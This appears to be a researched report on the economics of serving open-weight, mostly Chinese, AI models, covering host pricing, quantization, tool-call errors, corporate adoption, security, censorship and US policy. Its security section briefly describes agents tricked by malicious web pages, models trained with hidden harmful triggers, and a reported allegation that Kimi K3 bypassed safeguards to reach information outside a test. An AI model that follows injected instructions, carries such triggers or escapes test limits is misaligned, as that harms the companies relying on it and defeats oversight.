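Hosts copied developers' prices before 2026 too. For popular models, most hosts' list prices were within 5 percent of the developer's, according to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). The paper used data on 29 hosts from October to December 2025, collected by AI Ping, a service that routes requests among hosts of open-weight models. About 89 percent of the requests came from within China.

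Other features varied much more. Fewer than 0.3 percent of responses were slow on some hosts and nearly 5 percent on others, though the study doesn't give its cutoff for a slow response. Some hosts also offered a shorter context than others for the same model. Li and colleagues tested whether 18 hosts accepted requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use. On average, 12.2 hosts per model accepted OpenAI's format and only 3.6 accepted Anthropic's, so a program written for Claude would have worked with far fewer hosts.

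Errors were sometimes hard to detect. Some hosts returned a success code with an empty response, so a program couldn't distinguish a failure from a model that had produced no text. Others reported faults on their own machines as errors in the customer's request. Customers have to write code that recognises each of these cases before retrying, and the token price doesn't include that work.

The study also estimated how much users gain by routing requests to well-chosen hosts. About 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B, a small Alibaba model, cost 4,577 yuan when routed this way, 37.8 percent less than the 7,355 yuan they would have cost at Alibaba's own price. For DeepSeek V3.2, routing raised average speed by about 90 percent over DeepSeek's own service.

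The 37.8 percent is hard to reconcile with nearly uniform prices. The price comparison covers only selected popular models, so some hosts must have charged much less than Alibaba for this model. Li and colleagues didn't check whether the cheaper hosts' answers were as good. Several of them work for the company behind AI Ping, which benefits if customers believe that routing is worthwhile, a conflict of interest they disclose.

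### Do hosts compete by undercutting each other?

If every host sold the same service, customers would choose the cheapest one, and hosts would have to cut prices close to cost. Similar prices would be normal in such a market, so they don't prove that hosts avoid competing on price. But hosts with different chips and amounts of traffic should have different costs. When many of them charge exactly what the developer charges, they have probably copied its price.

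The practice was still common in late November. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* shows 21 standard offers from 17 hosts for the August version of V4 Pro. Nine had a list price of $1.32 for input and $3.96 for output, the same as DeepSeek's own peak-hour price. Three of those nine had discounts, of 5, 50 and 81 percent. So a minority of hosts did most of the price-cutting.

Customers of hosts with the same list price can still pay very different amounts, because some hosts find the repeated part of a request in their cache much more often than others. Among hosts that charged $3.96 for output and about $1.32 for new input, the average price customers paid for input ranged from $0.21 to $0.70. The host at $0.21 had 87 percent of the input in its cache, and the host at $0.70 had 52 percent. Part of the difference may come from the customers, since some send more repeated text than others,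 but a host also charges more for the same request if it no longer has the repeated text in its cache.

The cheapest host handled 9 percent of the model's tokens, while the most-used host handled 22 percent. At the average prices customers paid, a request with 50,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens cost 0.47 cents on the cheapest host and 1.17 cents on the most-used one. The most-used host generated 105 tokens per second, compared with 47 on the cheapest, and started to answer in about a quarter of the time.

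These shares reflect both OpenRouter's new routing and developers' own choices, and the cheapest host may have run out of capacity. They still fit Li and colleagues' finding that 77.1 percent of default routing settings among AI Ping's users put performance first. That preference is understandable at these prices, since the total saving on 1.5 million Qwen requests was 2,778 yuan, or about $420, and many companies would give that up to avoid making their users wait.

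Undercutting is only part of how hosts compete, and it changed prices by much less than the gap between Chinese models and American flagships. Competition may matter more by limiting what developers can charge for their own models, since more than 20 companies besides Moonshot sold access to its Kimi K2.6.

### Storing parameters with fewer bits

A host can cut its costs by quantizing a model, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 100 at 8 bits and 50 at 4 bits. It would need at least three chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each at 16 bits, but would fit on one at 4 bits. The chip also has less data to read for each token, so it can generate text faster.

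The drawback is that four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the host has to round each parameter to the nearest one. It usually stores a scaling factor for each small group of parameters to reduce the error, but the model still differs slightly from the original. OpenRouter warns that some hosts serve heavily quantized versions that perform worse than the same model on other hosts.

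Some developers release their models at low precision, however, so a low number of bits doesn't always mean that a host has reduced it. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, the developer released the model in int4. The hosts marked int4 in the table may be running the original, and SiliconFlow's fp8 version can't contain more information than Moonshot published. SemiAnalysis notes that DeepSeek released V4 Pro in a mixture of fp4 and fp8, so both labels can describe the original files.

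The evidence that quantization caused most of the differences between hosts is weak. OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) reported no measurable effect of quantization alone on the quality of tool calls. Hosts with very different precision had nearly identical median scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and one host that used fp4 even beat some that used fp8.

But those tests may miss some of the loss in quality. Moonshot uses a mathematics test that allows answers of up to 98,304 tokens, because it found that shorter tests can miss the effects of quantization and cache faults. Small errors have more chances to affect the answer when a model reasons for a long time. A host could therefore do well on a short test and still be worse at the long tasks that agents do.

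Customers also can't easily verify a host's stated quantization. In the Hacker News discussion *Kimi vendor verifier*, the operator of Glama, a smaller service that connects developers to models, said Glama had removed all third-party hosts because some were lying about their quantization. This is one person's account, without measurements.

### Shorter context and broken tool calls

Hosts can also save memory by offering a shorter context. In June, DeepSeek offered V4 Pro with a context of a million tokens, while Baidu offered 717,000, Io Net 600,000 and Together 512,000. A shorter context makes no difference to someone who sends short prompts, but a company that wants to analyse 600,000 tokens of code in one request can't use Together.

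Broken tool calls are a more common problem for agents. To use a tool, a model writes a short text in a strict format, giving the tool's name and the details it needs, such as a file to open. The host's software has to recognise this text and pass it on correctly. OpenRouter checks whether each call is validly formatted, names a tool that exists and includes the right details.

Even a low error rate adds up over a long job. If 8 percent of calls fail and the failures are independent, an agent has only a 19 percent chance of making 20 calls without an error. At a 1 percent error rate, the chance is 82 percent. An agent can often retry after an error, but it then rereads its record, and the customer pays for the extra tokens.

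These errors may have causes other than cost-cutting by hosts. Oliva attributed them mostly to the software that reads tool calls, which many hosts share, and found them most common just after a model's release. For Kimi K2, part of the problem was in files that came with the model. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, recommends versions of Kimi K2 with a corrected template for formatting conversations.

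### Moonshot's checks of Kimi hosts

Moonshot built a test to compare other hosts with its own service. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends each host the same prompts and checks whether the model calls a tool in the same cases as on Moonshot's service, and whether the calls are valid. Moonshot used 73 percent as a rough threshold for similarity, presumably because a model doesn't always make the same choice twice.

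In November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reported results for Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot's standard service made 1,958 tool calls and its faster version made 1,984, all in a valid format. The copy hosted by Fireworks also made only valid calls, but it made 1,703, which is 13 percent fewer than Moonshot's standard service. Moonshot's two versions differed by about 1 percent. The numbers don't show whether the missing calls mattered for the tasks.

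Moonshot expanded the test when it released K2.6 in April 2026. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports "widespread" differences between the company's own service and other hosts. Many of the low scores users reported came from wrong settings, such as the one that controls how randomly the model picks its next word. The new version has six tests, including reading text in images and fixing software bugs, and takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

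Moonshot competes with these hosts and benefits if customers distrust them. But it published most of the tests so others could repeat them, gave hosts early access to new models, and helped fix the shared software. It also planned a public ranking of hosts. The April announcement has scores only for Moonshot's own service, so it doesn't show how far behind the others were.

### What OpenRouter did about poor hosts

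OpenRouter began scoring tool calls in August 2025. In October it introduced Exacto, an option that sent requests only to hosts hand-picked for accurate tool calls. Scores on two agent benchmarks were 10 to 20 percent higher with Exacto than with default routing. At the time, OpenRouter announced in *Provider Variance* that it planned to test hosts soon after each new model came out, share the results with them privately, and stop using those that did too badly.

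Developers had to choose Exacto themselves, and its lists of hosts soon went out of date. In March 2026, OpenRouter therefore made an automatic version the default for requests with tools. About every five minutes, this version compares each model's hosts on speed, valid tool calls and benchmark scores, and ranks unusually poor ones last.

Oliva reported results from roughly the first two days. Tool-call errors fell from about 8 percent to about 1 percent for Z.ai's GLM-5 and GLM-4.7, and from 5.6 to 3.5 percent for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. DeepSeek V3.2's errors fell by only 16 percent, but its score on a test of airline customer service rose from 69 to 74 percent. The models hadn't changed, so these gains came from avoiding certain hosts, which suggests that price-based routing had been sending some of the traffic to bad ones.

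The new system missed some problems. OpenRouter occasionally found a host that used 30 percent more tokens than the median for the same tasks, perhaps because the model repeated itself. A customer would pay about 30 percent more there, which is more than the 22 percent saved by switching from Moonshot to the cheapest host of Kimi K2.6. In March, OpenRouter reported such cases to the hosts but didn't yet consider them when choosing where to send requests.

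Oliva acknowledged that avoiding poor hosts can cost slightly more. Developers who want the lowest price can tell OpenRouter to try the cheapest host first, but doing so bypasses its default quality checks.

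## Who switched, for what work, and what drawbacks did they accept?

American companies that described their use of Chinese models in 2026 mostly gave them routine work, such as writing emails and simpler coding, and kept American models for harder jobs. Chinese models therefore had a much larger share of tokens than of spending. On a marketplace run by the cloud company Vercel, DeepSeek processed 17 percent of the tokens in May but accounted for about 1 percent of the spending. Companies could keep their data out of China by using an American host, but this didn't fix security weaknesses or political bias in the model itself, or remove the risk that the US government would restrict it.

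### Lindy's move to DeepSeek

Lindy, a San Francisco startup with about 25 employees, sells an AI assistant that manages email and calendars. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, said in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that the company spent more on Anthropic's models than on payroll. In June he announced that Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek V4, which he called "just 10x cheaper".

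Škvorc writes in *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, on Lindy's engineering blog, that the company moved most of its traffic from Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini to V4 Flash. Sonnet still runs when a user selects it or when a job needs a more capable model. Costs fell by about 90 percent on the traffic that moved.

That saving is large, but smaller than the gap in list prices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 21 times as much as V4 Flash for input and 54 times as much for output, while a 90 percent saving means the old models cost only 10 times as much. Some of the traffic had run on Gemini, which may have been cheaper than Sonnet. Lindy also bought V4 Flash from the host Atlas Cloud, which may have charged more than DeepSeek, and V4 Flash may have needed more tokens for the same work.

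Switching to V4 Flash took Lindy's engineers far more work than changing a model's name in the code. They replayed real tasks on several models, including GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, and found that the same model could score differently on different hosts. They rewrote their prompts until V4 Flash roughly matched the old models' scores. Then they gave it to a small group of users, including their own colleagues, and spent several weeks checking whether people used the assistant less.

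An earlier candidate, Kimi K2.5, did well on the replayed tasks but failed almost immediately with real users. One complained that the assistant seemed to have had brain surgery overnight.

This kind of testing is worthwhile for a company whose largest expense is AI. A company that spends $1,000 a month on tokens would save $900 with the same 90 percent cut, enough to pay an engineer for nine hours at $100 an hour.

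Crivello told CNBC he would switch back if Anthropic cut its prices, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek*. He also reported better performance on many of Lindy's main tasks, in a post quoted by the venture capitalist Tunguz. Škvorc claims only that quality held up, and gives savings as the reason for the project.

### Coinbase, DoorDash and Airbnb

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase shifted much of its AI use to GLM and Kimi. On June 27 its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote that this and other steps had "cut our AI spend nearly in half", according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. That figure includes the other steps, so it doesn't show how much Coinbase saved by switching to the Chinese models.

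Coinbase could have halved its bill by moving 56 percent of its spending to Chinese models if they did the same work for a tenth of the price, or 53 percent if they did it for a twentieth. In another statement that Tunguz quotes, Coinbase said it routed prompts to cheaper models "where appropriate", and that in some cases this kept costs roughly flat while its token use grew. This suggests that Coinbase added cheap models to its mix and still paid for expensive ones.

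The delivery company DoorDash moved coding work to Kimi. Its chief technology officer, Andy Fang, told Gordon that the company delegates "lower-level work" to the model and gets better quality at a lower cost.

Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in a customer service agent launched in 2025. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap". By the following summer, the company was more guarded. According to Sinolytics, it told CNBC that its AI activity "primarily runs on U.S.-native models", that its use of Chinese models was "limited", and that it ran them only through American providers.

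By then Airbnb had a reason to play down its use of Chinese models, because the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) were investigating it. The committees' Republican chairs published a joint report in November. But Airbnb's two accounts could both be true, since a customer service agent can handle many conversations and still be a small part of a company's AI use.

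Some users had reasons besides price to choose Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Airbnb told the committees proprietary models offered "limited flexibility" compared with open-weight ones. Kimi K3, one of the most expensive Chinese models, attracted Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian. He told Chan and O'Brien (2026), in *Meet the American techies*, that he began using it for many everyday tasks in July because it seemed "snappier" than Claude Fable.

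### Companies that trained the models further

Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, took the published weights of Kimi K2.5, trained them further and sold the result as its own coding model, Composer 2. Customers can't do this with Claude or GPT-5.5 at any price. Cursor users' Composer 2 tokens don't appear as Kimi traffic on OpenRouter.

Tunguz quotes results that Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, reported from a test of the same approach. On 100 legal tasks, Kimi K2.6 passed 11 before extra training and 15 after it, while Claude Opus passed 14. Running the 100 tasks cost $84 on Kimi and $954 on Opus. That is $5.60 per passed task for Kimi and $68 for Opus, 12 times as much.

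A law firm would keep little of that advantage if a lawyer had to read every draft. If the lawyer took ten minutes at $300 an hour, or $50 a draft, each acceptable draft would cost $339 with Kimi and $425 with Opus, only 1.3 times as much. The calculation leaves out what Harvey spent on the extra training, and a difference of one task in 100 could easily be chance. Still, the test suggests that extra training can close a quality gap on a narrow kind of work.

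### A monthly bill with two models

In most of these cases, the company sent routine work to a cheap model and kept an expensive one for the rest. Krikorian told Axios that using a flagship for everyday work was like "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods." Axios lists routine coding, summaries, data extraction and customer service as typical work for the cheap model.

The simplest way to divide work between models is to set a fixed rule for each type of job. A company might send every meeting summary to V4 Flash and every change to its payment system to Opus. It can also let users choose, as Lindy does with Sonnet, or try the cheap model first and send the job to a more expensive one if the result fails a check.

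Suppose a company's agents take a million steps a month, each like the one in the earlier coding agent example. At May's prices, one step costs 7.25 cents on Claude Opus 4.7, 2.31 cents on GLM-5.1 and 0.11 cents on V4 Flash.

| Steps moved from Opus | Cheap model's bill | Opus bill | Total | Saving | Cheap model's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $72,500 | $72,500 | 0% | 0% |
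| 50% to V4 Flash | $553 | $36,250 | $36,803 | 49% | 1.5% |
| 90% to V4 Flash | $995 | $7,250 | $8,245 | 89% | 12% |
| 90% to GLM-5.1 | $20,790 | $7,250 | $28,040 | 61% | 74% |
| All to V4 Flash | $1,106 | $0 | $1,106 | 98% | 100% |

With a model as cheap as V4 Flash, the saving depends almost entirely on how much work the company can move. If half the steps have to stay on Opus, the bill can't fall by more than half, even if the other model were free.

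If the company moves 90 percent of its steps, it saves 81 percent with a model that costs a tenth as much as Opus and 85.5 percent with one that costs a twentieth as much. The exact size of the disputed "10 to 20 times" price gap therefore matters less than it seems.

If a tenth of the 900,000 steps sent to V4 Flash fail, the company pays another $6,525 for Opus to redo them. That is more than six times what it paid for V4 Flash, but the company still saves 80 percent.

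Most applications didn't split their work this way. Borri and colleagues found that only 35.8 percent of the applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in April 2026, and the median application sent all its tokens to one. An account can run several applications, which helps explain why the average account used more than five models. Splitting work within an application was much more common among large customers. On Vercel's marketplace, most applications with over a million requests used 11 or more models, according to the company's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026).

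### Share of tokens and share of spending

Vercel helps companies build and run websites and applications. Its AI Gateway works much like OpenRouter, and Vercel publishes each developer's share of tokens and spending. DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from less than 1 percent in April to 17 percent in May, after it released V4, while its share of spending stayed near 1 percent.

The table below combines figures for May and July with OpenRouter data from Borri and colleagues. The July figures come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Its open-weight total covers only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, all Chinese.

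| Marketplace and period | Models | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, week of April 13 | All open-weight models | 48.4% | 15.3% |
| Vercel, May | DeepSeek | 17% | about 1% |
| Vercel, May | Anthropic | 32% | 65% |
| Vercel, May, coding agents only | DeepSeek | 49% | 4% |
| Vercel, May, coding agents only | Anthropic | 28% | 70% |
| Vercel, July | Four Chinese developers | 36% | 8.6% |
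| Vercel, July | Anthropic | 29.8% | 65.1% |

Dividing a developer's share of spending by its share of tokens shows how its average price compares with other developers' prices. Among coding agents in May, a token from Anthropic cost about 31 times as much as one from DeepSeek. This is above the commonly cited range of 10 to 20 times, mainly because DeepSeek's models were much cheaper than other Chinese models. By July, an Anthropic token cost about 9 times as much as the average token from the four Chinese developers. Customers had begun to use Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which cost more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek's models.

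Vercel values every token at the developer's list price, so its figures leave out discounts. Borri and colleagues use what OpenRouter's customers paid. In their data, closed models cost 5.2 times as much per token as open-weight ones. This gap is smaller than Vercel's partly because the closed group includes small, cheap American models and the data end before DeepSeek released V4.

The same data go back to the first week of 2024, when open-weight models had 84.4 percent of tokens and 48.1 percent of spending. Users paid 5.8 times as much per token for closed models. That gap was about as wide as in April 2026, although the market was tiny and its models were very different.

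The companies that announced a switch mostly described leaving Anthropic or cutting back on it, but Vercel's totals don't show a general move away from Anthropic. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and the reports for May and July imply that total traffic grew about 2.5-fold between April and July and that Anthropic's token volume, given its share in each month, nearly tripled.

Google's volume fell by about a third over the same period, and its share dropped from nearly 40 percent to 11 percent. In July, most of the share Google lost went to DeepSeek, especially in personal assistants. Many customers were apparently replacing a cheap American model with a cheaper Chinese one. Anthropic's customers as a group were buying more from it, though it might have grown even faster without DeepSeek.

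### How many companies switched

Gordon reported that Chinese models accounted for 57 percent of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter in one week of July. The share of companies that had switched was much smaller. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites data from Ramp, which tracks business spending. In July, 6.1 percent of businesses that paid for AI paid for a platform that offers open-weight models, up from 4.5 percent in January. Some of them may have used only American models on those platforms.

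About one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Yet on August 22, open-weight models accounted for 62 percent of Vercel's tokens. If the proportion of customers using them hadn't changed much by then, a minority of customers produced most of the traffic.

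According to Uren, the House committees warned that marketplace data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models because the data miss companies that run a model on their own machines. The warning is fair, but running a large model this way requires expensive hardware and skilled staff.

### Data sent to China

A company that uses DeepSeek's own service sends its prompts to a Chinese company. A 2025 investigation, whose findings were published by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, concluded that DeepSeek's platform passed American users' data to China through unsecured networks. In April 2026, House committees told Airbnb that using Chinese models through outside systems could expose customers' data to companies subject to Chinese law, according to IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks*.

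Using an American host removes almost all of this risk, because the host can run the weights without any connection to the developer. The customer then has to trust the host with its data, as it would any cloud company. A customer using a marketplace also has to exclude the developer's own service, which may otherwise receive its requests.

Customers who avoided DeepSeek's own service gave up its very low prices but could still save a great deal. Lindy got its 90 percent reduction with a model hosted in the United States by an American company.

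### Security weaknesses in the model

A Chinese model could harm a company's systems in several ways. The downloaded file could contain hidden code that runs when the host loads it. An agent using the model could be easily tricked into following instructions on a malicious web page. Or the developer could have trained the model to behave badly in rare situations, such as writing insecure code when a prompt mentions a certain company.

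An American host can deal with the hidden code, but it can't remove a weakness that comes from training, because it runs the same weights as the developer. Even when the servers are in the United States, someone can trick an agent with internet access into sending data elsewhere.

DoorDash described its precautions to the House committees, and Uren quotes them. It accepts only secure file formats and checks each file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that DoorDash has the file the developer published, but not that the file is safe, so DoorDash also treats all the model's output and proposed actions as untrusted. For an agent, that could mean blocking a payment or file deletion until another program or a person approves it.

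The November report has weaker evidence on security than on adoption. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China wrote that Chinese models' behaviour and security may differ in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. Uren called this "a bit handwavy", since any AI model could have flaws that are hard to detect. That is a good objection to treating the finding as proof of a problem specific to Chinese models, but a company has more reason to worry about hidden flaws if it thinks a hostile government could influence the developer.

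The American company Frontier Security gave a more specific warning after testing Kimi K3. It said the model had bypassed safeguards and reached information outside the test, according to a Reuters report described in *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026). That article, published in the state-run Global Times, presents the warning as part of an American effort to create fear of Chinese models. Without comparable test results, the allegation doesn't show that Kimi K3 was less secure than American models.

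Chinese officials make similar accusations. China's industry ministry said Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, contained a "backdoor" that posed a serious threat, Sinolytics reported.

### Political censorship

The House committees also told Airbnb that Chinese models may "covertly censor and manipulate information pursuant to Chinese law", IANS reported. A developer can do this by putting a filter on its own service that blocks certain questions or answers, or by training the model to avoid a subject or repeat the government's position.

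Moving a Chinese model to an American host removes the filter, but the model's original training still affects its answers. A company with the weights can train the model further to change those answers, but must then test whether the change worked and whether the model got worse at anything else.

Political slant matters less when a model sorts invoices or answers questions about refunds, because it will seldom be asked about Taiwan or the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. A slanted answer would do more harm in a news summary or a history lesson, where a reader might not notice that the model had left something out. Companies can reduce this risk too by routing political subjects to another model.

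### Bans, contracts and disclosure

Political risk is the hardest to avoid, because restrictions usually depend on who made a model and not on where it runs. In October, the government made public an order that barred DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The November report recommended going much further. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists these proposals among its 12 recommendations:

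- Ban Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts.
- Remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.
- Stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on them.

These recommendations are not law. If Congress adopted the contract rule, a software company that used GLM for a federal customer would have to replace it, even if GLM ran on the company's own machines in Virginia. A startup with no government customers could keep using GLM unless it sold to companies that had government customers.

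The administration has also considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. Three people told Reuters that officials hoped this would discourage use of the models without a new ban, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* in November. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Under such a rule, a company like Airbnb would have to disclose its use of Qwen even if an American host ran the model.

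Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies if it found that they had stolen intellectual property by distilling American models. Depending on how officials wrote the sanctions, customers might keep weights they had already downloaded but lose access to updates and support.

The chairs compare Chinese models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Replacing it later took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The comparison doesn't fit most API customers well. Lindy needed weeks of testing to change models, but it had no equipment to remove, and it still used Sonnet for some jobs.

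It fits Anysphere better, because the company built its product on Kimi's weights and would have to repeat much of the training on another model. Anysphere told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", Mint reported. It also had a commercial reason to do so, because SpaceX, which completed its purchase of the company in August, develops its own AI models.

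## Does demand for tokens follow price?

Developers used some models far more when prices fell, but there is little evidence that price alone drew them away from Claude or GPT. In 2025 most tokens on OpenRouter went to closed models, whose parameters aren't public, although these cost about six times as much as open-weight ones. When two small OpenAI models became 60 and 90 percent cheaper in the summer of 2026, their daily usage rose 5.6-fold and 13.8-fold. But they had been available for less than three weeks, so some of that growth would probably have happened without the price cuts.

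### Price elasticity

Economists measure how buyers respond to a price with the price elasticity of demand:

elasticity = percentage change in quantity ÷ percentage change in price

If a host cuts its price by 10 percent and sells 5 percent more tokens, the elasticity is 5 ÷ −10, or −0.5. Elasticity is normally negative because people buy more when the price falls. Economists often drop the minus sign and say the elasticity is 0.5.

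Percentages work badly for large changes, so for those economists use logarithms:

elasticity = ln(new quantity ÷ old quantity) ÷ ln(new price ÷ old price)

The table uses this formula to show what a 90 percent price cut would do.

| Elasticity, without the minus sign | Tokens sold, times as many | Spending, times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 |

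When the price elasticity of demand is above one, a price cut makes buyers spend more in total. Commentators on AI call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that coal consumption had soared after steam engines became more efficient (Fortune, 2026).

### Three different responses

Suppose a developer runs Kimi on the host Fireworks. If another host cuts its price, the developer may move there and keep using Kimi. If OpenAI cuts its prices, the developer may replace Kimi with GPT. If Kimi gets cheaper, the developer may use it for jobs that weren't worth the money before.

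Price elasticity probably differs for the choice of host, the choice of model, and total token use. Hosts of the same model sell nearly the same thing, so a small price difference could move a lot of traffic. Models differ in what they can do, so a customer may stay with an expensive one. Total use should respond less than either, at least in the short run, because a price cut across the whole market can't draw customers from a rival.

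Chinese models could have overtaken American ones because customers switched models or because they added new work, but a move between hosts can't explain it. A company that starts a million new jobs on DeepSeek raises the Chinese share of tokens even if it leaves all its existing work on Claude. A rising share therefore doesn't prove that anyone switched, although switching is the usual explanation for the surge.

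### Changing host for the same model

The best-known estimate comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether a host that lowered its input price for an open-weight model then sold more tokens. It uses daily prices and token counts from OpenRouter's public pages. The 2025 data include the number of tokens processed by each of a model's main hosts.

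Better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular, so a simple comparison of prices and tokens would mislead. Demirer and colleagues therefore ran three comparisons, each holding more factors constant than the last. The strictest compared hosts of the same model on the same day and adjusted for each host's usual traffic. Borri and colleagues later repeated all three with the records they had licensed from OpenRouter.

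| What the comparison holds constant | Demirer and colleagues | Borri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The date | −0.55 | −0.45 |
| The date and the model | −1.08 | −1.17 |
| The model on that date, and the host's usual traffic for it | −1.11 | 0.28, not statistically significant |

Demirer and colleagues preferred the estimate of −1.11, which means a host that cut its price by 10 percent sold about 12 percent more tokens. Borri and colleagues got results close to the first two, but the effect of price disappeared in their strictest version. The margin of error on that estimate, about 0.7 either way, is small enough to rule out −1.11 for their data.

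The two teams covered different periods, and both had few price changes to study. In a typical week, only 5.5 percent of the open-weight offers on OpenRouter changed price. Hosts may also cut prices because they are losing customers, which would make price cuts look useless even if they helped.

Another problem is that OpenRouter often picks the host itself, and Demirer and colleagues warn that some of the price response may come from its routing software. If OpenRouter already used the inverse-square rule that it described in May 2026, a small host that halved its price would have received almost four times as many of the requests routed by default. That is an elasticity of nearly −2 without any customer making a decision. The estimate of −1.11 for all traffic could therefore reflect OpenRouter's routing more than developers' choices.

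Customers didn't always take the lowest price. Walker, OpenRouter's head of insights, writes in *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* that US hosts served 44 percent of the tokens on Chinese-built models. In June, US hosts had charged far more than DeepSeek for at least one of these models, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some customers of the US hosts were presumably paying extra to keep their data out of China, or for speed.

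### Most users passed over the cheap models in 2025

To explain the surge, it matters more whether people switch models to get a lower price. Demirer and colleagues compared the input prices of 152 models, adjusting for benchmark scores, context length, the model's age and its developer. Open-weight models were 87 percent cheaper than closed ones with the same score, which the paper rounds to 90 percent, so closed models cost about 8 to 10 times as much.

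The paper's introduction says that open-weight models' share of tokens stayed below 30 percent despite this gap. In the paper's data, however, the share rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December. The paper attributes the fall to popular new closed models from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, especially the cheap Grok Code Fast 1. Closed models led all year, but at times only narrowly.

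Not all open-weight models are Chinese. Aubakirova and Midha found that Chinese open-weight models averaged 13.0 percent of OpenRouter's weekly tokens in the year to November 2025, and other open-weight models averaged 13.7 percent. Studies that treat all open-weight models as one group therefore cover Meta's Llama and Mistral's models as well as DeepSeek's.

Aubakirova and Midha also found a very weak link between price and use. Models priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. At that rate, a model that cost a tenth as much as another would have about 15 percent more use.

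This figure almost certainly understates how much buyers care about price, because it doesn't hold quality constant. Claude Opus was widely used despite its high price because many developers thought it was good. If Anthropic had charged a tenth as much for the same model, its traffic would surely have grown by more than 15 percent.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, tried to account for quality using benchmark scores. They found that closed models averaged 80 percent of OpenRouter's monthly tokens at six times the price of open ones. Those figures imply that closed models received 96 percent of spending, consistent with the paper's own figure of more than 95 percent. Closed models scored only about 10 percent higher on key benchmarks, and open ones usually caught up within three to six months.

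Nagle and Yue then looked for customers who used a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and higher-scoring. If all of them had switched to the better open model, the average price on OpenRouter would have fallen by over 70 percent. They would have saved $104 million to $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025. Nagle and Yue extrapolate this to $24.8 billion for the whole market, although they estimate that OpenRouter carried just under 1 percent of that market.

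Those savings are probably overestimated, because the calculation uses prices per token and a cheaper model may need more tokens for the same job. Benchmarks also miss things that users notice, as Lindy's own tests of Kimi K2.5 did. Some of the apparently bad choices may have been sensible.

Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers may care about things the study didn't measure. They list the cost of switching, trust in a brand, lack of information and reluctance to use foreign models as possible explanations, but can't tell which mattered. Even if the true saving was only half as large, many developers in 2025 knew how to get cheaper tokens from the same marketplace but didn't.

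### How closely do open and closed models compete?

In a New York University thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) studied where customers go when a price changes, using weekly data on 53 models from August 24, 2025 to February 22, 2026. Changes in the list prices of individual models made up only 0.02 percent of the variation in price. The rest came from fixed differences between models, so there was almost nothing from which to estimate how customers respond to a price change.

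Lisk's solution was to combine models into 20 products, such as a developer's flagships or its cheapest models. A product's average price moves more than a single model's, and such movements made up 23 percent of the variation. Lisk then sorted the products into two groups, open and closed, and estimated this equation, known as a nested logit:

ln(product's market share) − ln(share of tokens bought elsewhere) = α × ln(price) + σ × ln(product's share of its group) + other factors

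The other factors include a quality score from LM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Alpha (α) captures the effect of price, and sigma (σ) captures how much the groups matter. When sigma is zero, the groups don't matter, and when it is close to one, customers hardly ever leave their group. Lisk estimated α at −0.211 and σ at 0.78.

These values give an average elasticity of −0.78 for a product's own price. If a developer raised the price of its flagship models by 10 percent, their use, measured in tokens, would fall by about 7 percent and revenue would rise by about 2 percent. Lisk suggests that AI companies may have kept prices below the most profitable level to win users in the market's early days.

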